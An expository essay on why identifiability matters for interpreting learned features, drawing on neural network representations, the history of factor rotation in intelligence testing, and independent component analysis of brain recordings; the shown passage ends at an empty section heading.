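# Why identifiability matters for interpreting learned features

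## What identifiability means and why reading features depends on it

A statistical model is identifiable when no two settings of its unknown quantities predict exactly the same data, so that data could in principle determine those quantities. Statisticians and econometricians have studied identifiability since at least 1950, and it matters most for models with hidden parts. For example, a psychologist may explain test scores by a few underlying abilities, and an AI researcher may explain a language model's behaviour by concepts inside it. Both estimate quantities that nobody has observed and then name them. If quite different quantities would have fitted the data just as well, it is not obvious what the names refer to.

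### Hidden variables and the features people read

A latent-variable model describes data as generated from unobserved variables z. These variables follow a distribution P_Z, and a mixing function f maps each z to an observation x, usually with noise. *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) combines the unknowns into one parameter, θ = (f, P_Z). Fitting the model means searching for a θ whose predicted distribution of observations matches the data.

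A representation is the list of numbers that a fitted model assigns to an observation. For a neural network, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, define it as the activations of one layer, so N inputs and D neurons give a table with N rows and D columns. A feature is a coordinate of that list, or a direction in the space, that somebody might interpret. Researchers sometimes use the word more loosely. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what evidence claims about language models need, note that it has been used for single neurons, directions, elements of a learned dictionary and pieces of a circuit, mostly without assuming a hidden cause behind each one. Work on recovering latent variables does make that assumption.

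### The definition, and a simulated coin

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the standard definition. Write P_θ for the distribution of data that the model predicts at the setting θ. The model is identifiable if

P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂.

Identifiability is a property of the model, not of the fitting method. If it fails, neither a better algorithm nor more data will help, because two parameter settings with the same distribution always make the same predictions.

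Their example is a coin. If someone tosses a real coin and the only parameter is the probability of heads, the model is identifiable, because the share of heads converges to that probability. Suppose the tosses instead come from a program that draws a hidden number z from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints heads whenever z is at least 0. The probability of heads is then Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, so the tosses can determine only the ratio μ/σ. Setting μ = 1 and σ = 2 gives the same ratio, 0.5, as μ = 2 and σ = 4. Heads comes up with probability 0.69 in both cases, so even a million tosses would not help anyone choose between them.

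Some facts about the hidden number, such as the sign of μ, are the same in every setting that fits. We could also make the model identifiable by setting σ = 1, but we would learn nothing about the program by doing so, because a unique answer can come from a convention rather than from the data.

The same thing happens in neural networks, on a larger scale. An autoencoder has an encoder r, which turns an input x into a representation r(x), and a decoder q, which rebuilds the input from it. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − q(r(x))‖². Take any invertible map a, insert it after the encoder, and undo it before the decoder. The output is

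q(a⁻¹(a(r(x)))) = q(r(x)),

so the error is unchanged for every input, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out, while the representation is now a(r(x)). Suppose the two original coordinates tracked the loudness of speech, s, and of music, m. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with (s + m)/√2 and (m − s)/√2, roughly the overall loudness and the balance between the two. Someone who inspected the rotated network would report different features, with equally good reconstruction to back them up.

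This holds only if the encoder and decoder are flexible enough to absorb the inserted map and the loss does not depend on the representation in any other way. A penalty on using many coordinates at once can distinguish between representations that would otherwise have the same loss. Sparse autoencoders rely on such a penalty, but their features still change with the random seed. Psychologists encountered the linear case of this problem long ago, because the factors used to explain mental test scores can be rotated without changing the fit.

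This also happens in practice. Syrota and colleagues trained the same kind of model from scratch several times on measurements of gene activity in cells. Each run found similar clusters, but the distances between them changed markedly. A biologist might therefore conclude from one run's plot that two cell types are closely related, and from another's that they are not.

### How much can change without changing the fit

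Taken literally, the definition is too strict for most purposes, because it treats two fits as different even if they only list the same features in a different order. Researchers therefore usually ask for identifiability up to a stated class of changes. How much a result then tells us about the features depends mostly on how large that class is. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) illustrates three such classes with an electrical circuit whose latent variables are temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. The table uses the same circuit and adds two classes.

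| What may differ between equally good fits | Example | What every fit still agrees on | What they may disagree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, sign and scale of the coordinates | (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) | One coordinate tracks temperature alone, and equal steps along it are equal steps in temperature | Which end is "hot"; which feature varies most; distances between observations |
| A separate, possibly curved, rescaling of each coordinate | (tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V) | One coordinate tracks temperature alone, and it ranks observations correctly or exactly in reverse | Whether equal steps mean equal changes |
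| Rotation or reflection of the whole space | T and I replaced by (T + I)/√2 and (T − I)/√2 | Distances and angles between observations, hence neighbours and clusters | What any single coordinate tracks |
| Any invertible linear map | Every coordinate a different weighted sum of T, R, I and V | Whether a flat boundary separates two groups; which quantities a weighted sum of coordinates can recover | Distances, angles and single coordinates |
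| Any invertible map | Every coordinate a different curved function of all four | Which observations differ, and so what information is present | Nearly everything about how the information is laid out |

The rows are ordered roughly from the strongest guarantee to the weakest. The order is only rough because a curved rescaling of one coordinate is not a linear map, so the classes are not fully nested. Under separate rescaling, a researcher knows what each coordinate represents but cannot trust the distances. Rotation preserves distances but mixes the coordinates, so the researcher no longer knows what each one represents.

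Researchers also disagree about which changes to a representation to treat as harmless. Klabunde and colleagues describe one dispute, in which Raghu and colleagues proposed ignoring all invertible linear maps because a network's next linear layer could undo them. Kornblith and colleagues objected that all full-rank representations would then count as the same when they have more dimensions than there are observations, and that linear changes do affect training. They preferred to ignore only rotations and reflections. But even these matter when the axes already have meanings, as in word representations built so that one axis runs from "dark" to "bright".

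Models that fit the data equally well can give different cosine similarities. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and people use it to judge how alike two words or products are. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear models, including some that approximate a table of data by a product of two smaller matrices, ABᵀ. In some of these models, one can multiply each column of A by any nonzero factor and divide the matching column of B by the same factor. The product stays the same, but the cosines can change. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have cosine 0, but doubling the first coordinate of each changes it to 0.6. In other models, regularisation, a penalty that keeps the numbers small, makes the cosines unique, but that does not make them meaningful.

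*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) attributes the problem to the training objective rather than to cosine similarity, and shows that forcing the vectors to unit length removes the freedom to stretch them. Both sides can be right, because whether a measurement means anything depends on the measurement together with the class of permitted changes. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the same point and recommends favouring quantities that stay the same under every permitted change.

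The model's assumptions determine the class. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, prove that a change goes undetected only if the permitted mixing functions and the permitted latent distributions both allow it. Linear mixing alone would allow every invertible linear map. If the latent variables are also assumed to be independent standard normals, only rotations and reflections remain, because any other linear map would change their distribution. More assumptions can shrink the class further, and much of the research on identifiability is a search for assumptions that do so and that real data might satisfy. The guarantee concerns the function from latent variables to data and does not necessarily extend to a network's weights, because neurons in a layer can be swapped without changing what the network computes.

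Another option is to study the relations between latent points instead of their coordinates. Syrota and colleagues define the distance between two latent points as the length of the shortest path between them after the path is passed through the decoder. They prove that this distance is the same in every equally good fit, even when the fits differ by an arbitrary smooth invertible map. The proof assumes, among other things, that the decoder never sends two latent points to the same output, which some common models do not guarantee. It also takes a way of measuring distance between observations as given. Still, the result shows that we can learn some of the geometry of an unidentifiable model even though its coordinates may be arbitrary.

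### Agreement between fits, and agreement with the truth

So far "identifiable" has meant that the fits agree with one another. People often want the stronger property that the fits also agree with whatever produced the data. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. They trace the weaker notion to mathematical statistics and the stronger one to econometrics, in particular to a 1950 paper by Koopmans and Reiersøl.

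The definitions for the exact case use the function f_θ that computes a trained model's representation, a group H of changes we agree to ignore, and the set of all settings θ that minimise the expected loss.

- **Statistical identifiability up to H:** for any two minimisers θ and θ′ there is a change h in H with f_θ = h ∘ f_θ′.
- **Structural identifiability up to H:** there are true latent values u(x) behind each observation, and for every minimiser θ there is a change h in H with h ∘ f_θ = u.

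Nelson and colleagues also allow a small error ε in place of exact equality, since real networks are unlikely to match perfectly.

Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because two representations that both match the truth up to a transformation in H must also match each other up to a transformation in H. If h turns f_θ into u and h′ turns f_θ′ into u, then f_θ = h⁻¹ ∘ h′ ∘ f_θ′, and h⁻¹ ∘ h′ belongs to H because H is a group.

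Fits can agree with each other and still be wrong. Suppose y = x² exactly, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and several analysts fit a straight line by least squares. With enough data, they all get y = x − 1/6, which is negative for x below 1/6, although x² is never negative. Nelson and colleagues use misspecified regression to make this point, and add that the analysts have still recovered something real, the straight line closest to the true function. A claim of structural identifiability therefore needs to specify which structure is identified.

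Optimal fits that disagree beyond H refute the claim that the model recovers the true latent variables up to H, but fits that agree don't prove it. Retraining is therefore an easy way to test the weaker half of a structural claim, that fits agree with each other. Testing whether they recover the true variables requires knowing u, which usually means using synthetic data, and even then recovery is hard to score. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues examined a common score that pairs each learned coordinate with one true variable and reports how well they correlate. When the true variables were strongly correlated with each other, the score rose as high as 0.97 for representations that still mixed them.

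The meaning of "the true latent variables" is also less clear than it looks. In the circuit, temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage, so the four quantities have only two degrees of freedom. A model that recovered only temperature and current would lose no information. Which set of variables counts as the right one depends on what it will be used for.

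### The argument from identifiability

With these definitions in place, the case for demanding identifiability before interpreting features runs as follows.

1. Some models have several equally good fits whose features differ by more than the changes one has agreed to ignore.
2. The data bear on the choice between fits only through how well each one fits.
3. So the data do not decide between the features of one such fit and those of another.
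4. To read a feature as structure in the data is to claim that the data favour it over its rivals.
5. So only what all the equally good fits share can count as structure in the data.

Hyvärinen and colleagues put the upshot bluntly: it seems "futile to interpret" the quantities in a model that is not identifiable.

One objection to step 2 is that scientists know things besides the data. For example, a sound engineer knows that speech and music come from separate sources and will prefer the fit that separates them. That seems right, but using this knowledge adds an assumption or an extra measurement to the model, and the enlarged model may or may not be identifiable. The feature then depends partly on what the engineer already believed, which is worth stating if the feature is later used as evidence for that belief.

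Step 4 is more contestable. The sum and difference of two loudnesses are as much facts about a recording as either loudness alone. *Position* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the theory of self-supervised learning, gives the example of colour, where the same images can be described by amounts of red, green and blue or by hue, saturation and brightness. In that sense, a feature from an unidentifiable model can still describe something real. But the data don't support the stronger claim that these features, rather than the others, are the units from which the data arose. Most interpretations of features rely on that stronger claim, since saying "the network has a speech detector" is supposed to rule out alternatives.

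Researchers can also avoid claims about structure and judge interpretability by success at well-chosen tasks, a pragmatic position due to Nanda and colleagues. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues respond that success on one task supports expectations about another only if it has ruled out internal explanations that would do well on the first and fail on the second, which amounts to requiring identifiability. This argument is persuasive for new conditions but weaker when conditions stay fixed. For example, a linear classifier works equally well on any invertible linear transformation of its inputs, and its user may never need to know what the coordinates mean.

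If all five steps hold, identifiability is necessary for reading features but not sufficient. If the model is wrong, its fits can agree on a distortion, like the straight line fitted to the parabola. Guarantees of recovery also depend on facts about how the data were generated, which the user may be unable to check. For example, *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves that networks trained on labels can recover the latent variables under some conditions, and that recovery generically fails when there are too few dimensions.

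Identifiability results generally assume infinite data and training that reaches the best possible loss, as Reizinger and colleagues stress. Real training never meets these conditions, and analyses of finite samples are rare. The tolerance ε of Nelson and colleagues does not account for this, because it measures how much optimal fits can differ from one another, not how far an actual network is from the optimum. Two training runs may therefore give different results even if the model is identifiable, because one of them stopped at a poor solution.

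Finally, a feature may be unique and still be hard to interpret. Hyvärinen and colleagues observe that components recovered from nonlinear mixtures are often very hard to interpret, because the neural network that computes them is hard to visualise. They suggest that such a component might still serve as a biomarker. A clinic could use it to detect a disease without knowing what it measures, provided that refitting the model recovered the same component.

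## Factor analysis of mental tests and the freedom to rotate factors

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many measurements using a few unobserved variables, called factors. Psychologists developed it in the early twentieth century for mental tests, because people who do well on one test usually do better than average on others. They disagreed for decades about whether the factors reflected one general intelligence or several separate abilities. More test scores could not have settled the part of this dispute that depended on the choice of rotation, because the model fits equally well under any rotation of the factors.

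### Why rotation leaves the data unchanged

Write x for one person's test scores, each standardised to mean 0 and variance 1. The model is

x = As + n.

Here s contains the person's values on the factors. The matrix A has a row for each test and a column for each factor, and its entries, called loadings, give the weight of each factor in each test. The noise n covers whatever is specific to a single test, including measurement error. The factors are uncorrelated standard normal (Gaussian) variables. The noise terms are also normal, and are uncorrelated with the factors and with one another.

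Means and covariances determine a normal distribution completely. The means here are zero, and the covariances are

Cov(x) = AAᵀ + D,

where D is the diagonal matrix of noise variances. Now take any rotation U, so that UUᵀ = UᵀU = I, and replace the loadings A by AU and the factors s by Uᵀs. Since

(AU)(Uᵀs) = As,

every person's scores stay the same. The new factors have covariance UᵀU = I, so they are again uncorrelated standard normals, as the model requires. The covariances of the tests do not change either, because (AU)(AU)ᵀ = AAᵀ, so the data cannot favour A over AU.

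Hyvärinen and colleagues use a simple count to show why the covariances between tests can't determine A. With n tests and n factors, A has n² entries, but the tests have only about n²/2 distinct covariances, so there are more unknowns than equations. This argument depends on the factors being normally distributed, and independent component analysis avoids the problem by assuming that they are not.

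Many psychologists let the factors correlate, since abilities plausibly do. Mulaik (2004) shows in *Factor Analysis* that any invertible linear map, not just a rotation, can then be applied to the factors without changing how well the model fits the data.

### One set of correlations, two accounts of ability

Suppose two verbal tests and two spatial tests have the loadings in the second and third columns below. The next two columns give the loadings after a 45-degree rotation, which replaces each pair (a, b) with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2.

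| Test | Verbal | Spatial | General | Contrast | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| 2. Reading | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| 3. Mazes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.78 | −0.35 | 0.73 |
| 4. Puzzles | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.78 | −0.21 | 0.65 |

The correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. For tests 1 and 2, the verbal and spatial factors give 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68, and the rotated factors give 0.605 + 0.075 = 0.68. For tests 1 and 3, the sums are 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48 and 0.605 − 0.125 = 0.48. The other four correlations are also the same for both sets of factors.

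One psychologist could therefore report two abilities, verbal and spatial. Another could rotate these factors and report a single general ability that matters equally in every test, plus a tendency to be better at words than at shapes. If the first psychologist finds that someone is one standard deviation above average in verbal ability and one below in spatial ability, the second would find that the same person has exactly average general ability and a strong verbal leaning.

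The rotation does not change the number of factors or the two-dimensional subspace they span in the space of test scores. Each test also keeps its communality, the share of its variance that it has in common with the other tests, which is the sum of its squared loadings. If we draw each test as an arrow with its loadings as coordinates, the angles between the arrows stay fixed too. Tests 1 and 2 are 9 degrees apart and tests 1 and 3 are 49 degrees apart, wherever we put the axes.

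The data can fix the communalities and the subspace only if there are enough tests. Two factors and four tests involve eight loadings, or seven unknowns after discounting the angle of rotation, but four tests have only six correlations. Communalities of about 0.56 for tests 1 and 3 and 0.85 for tests 2 and 4 would reproduce all six correlations exactly. A fifth test gives ten correlations and nine unknowns, which is generally enough to fix the communalities and the subspace.

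### Spearman's general ability and Thomson's dice

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported in *General Intelligence* how pupils' standings correlated across four school subjects, pitch discrimination and musical talent. Classics correlated 0.83 with French, 0.78 with English and 0.63 with music. Spearman could order the six activities so that the correlations fell along nearly every row and column of the table, and he called this pattern a hierarchy. He concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate only because they all draw, to different degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

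A single factor would produce such a pattern. If test i has the loading aᵢ on that factor, tests i and j correlate at aᵢaⱼ, so the columns of the table are proportional to one another. For four tests with correlations rᵢⱼ, it follows that

r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃.

Spearman's school came to use this as the test for a single common factor. In the four-test example, the three products are 0.46, 0.27 and 0.28, so one factor is not enough, and both the general ability and the contrast in the table are needed.

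But passing the test doesn't establish a general ability. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) imitated ten mental tests with dice. Each score was the total of a set of dice, and two tests correlated because they shared some dice. For example, one test used 20 dice and another 21, with 5 in common, so their expected correlation was 5/√(20 × 21) = 0.244. Of the 145 dice, 109 belonged to only one test, and none counted towards more than five. Yet the expected correlations differed on average by only 0.016 from those of a design in which 19 dice counted towards every test. Thomson estimated that it would take more than a thousand subjects to tell the two designs apart. When he and his students threw the dice for an imaginary class of 36 boys, Spearman's criterion averaged 1.04, where 1 meant a perfect hierarchy.

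Thomson chose the arrangement of dice deliberately, and he warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction. The mathematics left its existence open. This ambiguity is also milder than the freedom to rotate factors, because the two designs predict slightly different correlations and a large enough sample would distinguish them.

His later theory removed even that difference. It supposes that the mind contains a large number N of small elements, which he called bonds, and that test i draws on each of them independently with probability pᵢ. Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, sets out the algebra. Two tests share pᵢpⱼN bonds on average, so their expected correlation is

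pᵢpⱼN / √(pᵢN × pⱼN) = √(pᵢpⱼ).

A single general factor with loadings √pᵢ and √pⱼ predicts the same correlation between two tests as a model in which the tests draw on proportions pᵢ and pⱼ of the bonds. For example, tests that draw on 64% and 25% of the bonds correlate at 0.4, and so do tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 on general ability.

Tredoux sides with Spearman, arguing that a bond that can contribute to any test is already a piece of general ability, so Thomson only divided Spearman's factor, known as g, into small parts. That seems a fair objection if Thomson meant to do away with general ability. But it doesn't show whether g is one thing in the mind or the combined effect of thousands, because the correlations would be the same either way. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, credit Thomson with seeing that the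 data did not require Spearman's interpretation.

### Thurstone's several abilities

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone allowed as many factors as were needed to explain the correlations. In *The Vectors of Mind*, Thurstone (1934) pointed out that one can determine how many common factors there are without determining what they are. He reanalysed twenty tests that William Brown had used to support Spearman, and found that they required two factors and fell into two clusters, one verbal and one perceptual. Brown had identified the perceptual cluster with g and attributed the remainder to verbal ability. Thurstone replied that it would be just as logical to call the verbal cluster general and the perceptual one special.

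Thurstone's first remedy was to define abilities by the clusters themselves, since rotating the axes does not change how the clusters lie relative to one another, but he still hoped to find the right axes. Because all mental tests correlate positively, their arrows fit inside a cone. An axis through the middle of the cone looks like general intelligence, but it forces the remaining factors to have some negative loadings, and Thurstone found it hard to make psychological sense of a negative ability. Axes along the edge of the cone avoid negative loadings. The same choice arises in the four-test example, where using the middle axis gives two tests negative loadings on the contrast, −0.35 and −0.21.

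A preference for positive loadings is an assumption about what abilities are like, and the correlations can't confirm it. Thurstone seems to have recognised this. He expected the axes at the edge to match independent genetic elements, and thought that isolating the mental abilities would be essentially a problem in genetics.

### Choosing the most readable rotation

Thurstone then proposed a criterion for placing the axes, which he called simple structure. Browne (2001), in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, lists its five rules in their 1947 form. Every test should have a zero loading on at least one factor, and every factor should have at least as many zeros as there are factors. The other three govern how the zeros fall for each pair of factors. The idea is that each test uses only some of the abilities and each ability enters only some of the tests.

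Researchers at first rotated by hand, over weeks, and let their knowledge of the tests guide them. Computers then made it possible to optimise a formula instead. The most popular is varimax, from Kaiser (1958), in *The Varimax Criterion for Analytic Rotation in Factor Analysis*. For m tests with loadings aᵢⱼ, it chooses the rotation that maximises

V = Σⱼ [ (1/m) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ⁴ − ((1/m) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ²)² ].

The bracketed term is the variance of the squared loadings in column j. It is large when a factor has some strong loadings and some near zero, which makes the factor easy to name. Kaiser's preferred version first rescales each test's loadings so all tests count equally.

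In the four-test example, V is 0.104 for the verbal and spatial factors and 0.002 after the 45-degree rotation. These are the highest and lowest values any rotation can reach, so varimax yields two abilities. This result was nearly inevitable because a factor that loads equally on every test has squared loadings with no variance.

An older criterion, quartimax, applies the same idea to the rows of the table, so that each test is easy to describe. It maximises the sum of the fourth powers of all the loadings. That sum is 1.37 for the verbal and spatial factors and 1.50 for the general factor and the contrast, again the two extremes, so quartimax yields one general ability. Kiers (2016) quotes Kaiser's complaint that quartimax "will often give a general factor". Two reasonable definitions of readability therefore lead to opposite conclusions about intelligence from the same correlations.

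We can check whether an interpretable rotation is correct when someone has constructed the data from known factors. Thurstone made up thirty boxes, calculated 26 measurements for each from three basic characteristics, and recovered the three characteristics by hand. Browne reports that varimax and another standard method, direct quartimin, both fail on these data, mainly because only three of the 26 measurements depend on a single characteristic. Both methods are designed to find a simpler pattern than the one in these data.

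Revelle and Rocklin observe that researchers rotate factors to make them interpretable, and would not bother if they only wanted to summarise the data. But a criterion that selects for interpretability will return fairly interpretable factors whether or not they correspond to anything real, so interpretability is weak evidence that they do.

### Simple structure as a claim about the mind

Simple structure is best defended as a hypothesis about abilities rather than a preference for tidy tables, and Mulaik presents Thurstone's reasoning this way. Suppose most tests in a domain depend on only some of its factors. If there are three factors, the tests that don't depend on the first all lie in one plane, and the same is true for the second and third. The factors lie where these planes intersect. A different selection of tests from the same domain would define the same planes and therefore the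 same factors.

Such a hypothesis can be wrong if it sets enough loadings to zero. With two correlated factors, we can always turn the axes until test 1 has no spatial loading and test 3 has no verbal loading. These two zeros are a convention, like setting σ = 1 for the simulated coin, and they would fit any data that two factors fit. Further zeros are predictions about the correlations: if tests 1 and 2 measured only verbal ability and tests 3 and 4 only spatial ability, r₁₃r₂₄ would equal r₁₄r₂₃. In the example the products are 0.269 and 0.281, so this hypothesis is false, though a real study would need a very large sample to show it.

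Researchers can also state in advance which factors they expect. Mulaik describes a study in which Carlson and Mulaik had 280 students rate descriptions of people on fifteen scales, such as friendly–unfriendly and smart–stupid. They had chosen the scales to represent friendliness, ability and extraversion, plus a fourth factor for "helpful" and "cooperative". The rotated loadings followed the expected pattern, which supports the claim about how the scales group together. However, the choice of scales built in much of that grouping, and the study analyzed ratings of described people rather than the people themselves.

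Replication across different batteries of tests is a stricter check, which some factors fail, and Kaiser regarded it as more fundamental than simple structure. Suppose a psychologist defines general ability as the average direction of the four tests, then adds two more tests with the same loadings as the two verbal ones. The general axis turns 7 degrees towards the verbal tests, and its loadings change from 0.78 on every test to 0.81 on vocabulary and 0.73 on mazes. Thurstone objected that the exact definition of g varied in this way from one set of tests to another. Factors fixed by planes of zero loadings would not move if these tests were added.

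But batteries may agree because of the rotation method. Kaiser proved that, for two pure clusters of tests, varimax gives the same factors however many tests each cluster contains. Kiers points out that this result does not extend to more than two factors, and that any criterion based on the variances of columns would have the same property. Batteries may also agree because their designers copied the same kinds of test. Replication is most informative when the new tests are quite different from the old ones and rival rotations predict different loadings for them.

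Evidence from outside the correlations could do more to help choose between these accounts. Suppose an injury or training changed scores on vocabulary and reading but not on mazes and puzzles. An account with a separate verbal ability would explain this more simply than one with a general ability and a contrast between the two kinds of test, because the general ability and the contrast would both have to change by matching amounts.

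### What psychometricians say now

Most specialists accept a hierarchy that includes both general and specific abilities. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports wide consensus that general intelligence is at the top, and adds that more specific abilities improve long-term forecasts of important social outcomes. Researchers can build a hierarchy by letting the factors correlate and then analysing those correlations. In the four-test example, an axis through the middle of each pair of tests gives a verbal and a spatial ability that correlate at 0.77, which a general factor above them could explain. With only two abilities, however, the data would determine only the product of their loadings on the general factor, not each loading separately.

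Advice on rotation has changed more than practice. Browne found in 2001 that varimax was still the most common rotation method in leading psychology journals, although correlated factors are probably more appropriate in most applications. Mulaik tells readers who want a genuine simple structure to avoid varimax, because it forces the factors to be uncorrelated.

The consensus on a hierarchy does not settle what g is. Bartholomew and colleagues note that van der Maas and colleagues have added a third model to Spearman's and Thomson's. According to Tredoux, the psychologist Arthur Jensen thought Thomson's bonds theory was too vague to falsify directly, while Hans Eysenck thought it unlikely given reaction times on elementary tasks.

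## Independent component analysis of mixed signals and brain recordings

The freedom to rotate factors comes from assuming that they are normally distributed (Gaussian). Independent component analysis (ICA) drops this assumption. It treats observations as mixtures of independent sources, and if at most one source is Gaussian, the data determine the mixture almost completely. Neuroscientists use ICA to separate brain activity from signals produced by the eyes, heart and muscles, and to identify networks within the brain.

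### Two voices and two microphones

Hyvärinen and Oja (1999), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce the problem with two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, with weights that depend on its distance from each speaker. If s contains the two voices at one moment and x the two recordings, then

x = As,

where the mixing matrix A contains the weights. Anyone who knew A could invert it and recover the voices. ICA has to estimate both A and s from the recordings alone.

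This is the equation of factor analysis without the noise, but with stronger assumptions about the sources. They must be independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others, and at most one may be Gaussian. The basic model also has as many recordings as sources. Under these conditions, A is unique except for the order, sign and scale of its columns. Hyvärinen and colleagues credit this result to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) made it well known and also gave an efficient algorithm.

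The remaining ambiguity is mostly harmless. The order of the recovered voices is arbitrary. We also can't tell from the recordings whether a voice is loud or just close to the microphones, because doubling a source and halving its column of A leaves x unchanged. But the product of the source and its column doesn't change either, so we can still learn how much each voice contributes to each recording.

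### Why the original sources stand out

The covariances of the recordings determine about half of the unknowns in A. We can first transform the recordings so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1, a step called whitening. The only unknown left in A is then a rotation, possibly with a reflection. With two sources, the rotation is described by a single angle, which factor analysis could not determine.

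To find the angle, we need a quantity that changes with it. One such quantity is excess kurtosis, which for a variable y with mean 0 is

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3(E[y²])².

Kurtosis is 0 for a Gaussian, negative for flat distributions, and positive for distributions with a sharp peak and heavy tails. The kurtosis of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their kurtoses, and multiplying a variable by c multiplies its kurtosis by c⁴.

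Suppose both sources are uniform between −√3 and √3, which gives them variance 1. Then E[s⁴] = 1.8, so each has excess kurtosis 1.8 − 3 = −1.2. The projection at angle θ is y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ, and therefore

kurt(y) = −1.2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

The table compares this with what happens when one or both sources are Gaussian.

| Angle θ | Two uniform sources | First uniform, second Gaussian | Two Gaussian sources |
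|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1.20 | −1.20 | 0 |
| 15° | −1.05 | −1.04 | 0 |
| 30° | −0.75 | −0.68 | 0 |
| 45° | −0.60 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 60° | −0.75 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 90° | −1.20 | 0 | 0 |

Mixing the uniform sources makes them look more Gaussian, as the central limit theorem suggests. The projections with kurtosis furthest from 0 are the original sources, at 0 and 90 degrees. If one source is Gaussian, searching for the kurtosis furthest from 0 finds the uniform source, and the Gaussian one must be at right angles to it. If both sources are Gaussian, every angle gives the same kurtosis, so the search can't identify them.

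The wrong projections are also dependent, even though they are uncorrelated. At 45 degrees, the sum (s₁ + s₂)/√2 reaches its maximum only when both sources are at their maximum, and then the difference (s₁ − s₂)/√2 is 0. Similarly, in the earlier example of speech and music, if the two loudnesses are independent and not both Gaussian, then overall loudness and the balance between the two are dependent, so ICA can reject them as the sources.

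Kurtosis doesn't prove the general result, because a few non-Gaussian distributions also have a kurtosis of 0. Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for sources with smooth densities. Suppose a rotation U turned the independent sources s into a second independent set, y = Us. The log density of independent variables is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable, so its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal. In terms of the original sources, this matrix is

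U diag(d₁, …, dₙ) Uᵀ,

where dᵢ is the second derivative of the log density of source i. For a Gaussian source with variance 1, dᵢ is −1 everywhere. If all the sources are Gaussian, the matrix is therefore −I whatever U is, and the condition rules nothing out. For a non-Gaussian source dᵢ varies, so if at most one source is Gaussian, there is a point at which all the dᵢ differ. The columns of U are then eigenvectors of a diagonal matrix with distinct eigenvalues, and such a matrix has only the coordinate axes as eigenvectors. U can therefore do no more than reorder the sources and flip their signs.

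The proof requires the sources to be independent as well as non-Gaussian. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) studies a condition weaker than independence and shows that, under it, non-Gaussianity alone does not guarantee a unique answer. The mixing must also be linear, since independence does not identify sources mixed by an arbitrary nonlinear function.

### Eye blinks, heartbeats and a digital watch

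Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical potentials on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields around the head. Linear mixing is a reasonable assumption for both, because the fields from different sources add up at each sensor. Researchers interpret a separated component using both its time course and its column of A, which shows how strongly it reaches each sensor. For example, they label a component a blink if it jumps whenever the person blinks and is strongest near the eyes.

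Hyvärinen and Oja describe a test in which researchers deliberately created some of the sources. A person wearing a 122-channel MEG helmet blinked, moved their eyes from side to side and clenched their teeth for up to 20 seconds, while a digital watch lay a metre away. ICA found separate components for the blinks, the sideways eye movements, the heartbeat, the watch and one noisy sensor. Clenching produced two components, which seemed to come from two sets of muscles. The watch appeared only after the researchers had filtered out slow changes in the signal. They also recorded the eyes and heart directly and kept these channels out of the ICA, so they could compare the components against them.

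Researchers can rarely check recovered sources against known causes in real data. This test involved only one person, though, and the sources that could be checked were artefacts rather than brain activity.

Pizzo, Roehri and colleagues (2019), in *Deep brain activities can be detected with magnetoencephalography*, checked MEG components against simultaneous recordings from electrodes already implanted in the brains of 14 patients with epilepsy. In eight patients, at least one component matched activity recorded by the electrodes in or near the hippocampus or amygdala, which lie deep in the temporal lobe. The researchers also estimated where components came from using only their field patterns, which confirmed a deep origin for eight of the nine components for which the estimate fitted well. Only 5 of 115 components were visible in the MEG signal at the moment of an epileptic discharge, so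 ICA was mostly recovering activity that other signals had hidden.

However, the researchers had used the electrodes to choose which stretches of MEG to analyse, so the electrodes had helped to find these components. When they ran ICA on the continuous MEG instead, six patients had matching components, and the field patterns confirmed a deep origin in four of them. The deep components also rarely reappeared when the researchers changed the filter or the choice of time periods. A few components matched the hippocampus and the thalamus together, so a single component can reflect a network rather than one place. How well MEG detects deep sources is still debated, according to *Magnetoencephalography (MEG) Augments Semiology in Stereotactic Electroencephalography (SEEG) Evaluations*, a 2026 review.

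### Maps of brain networks

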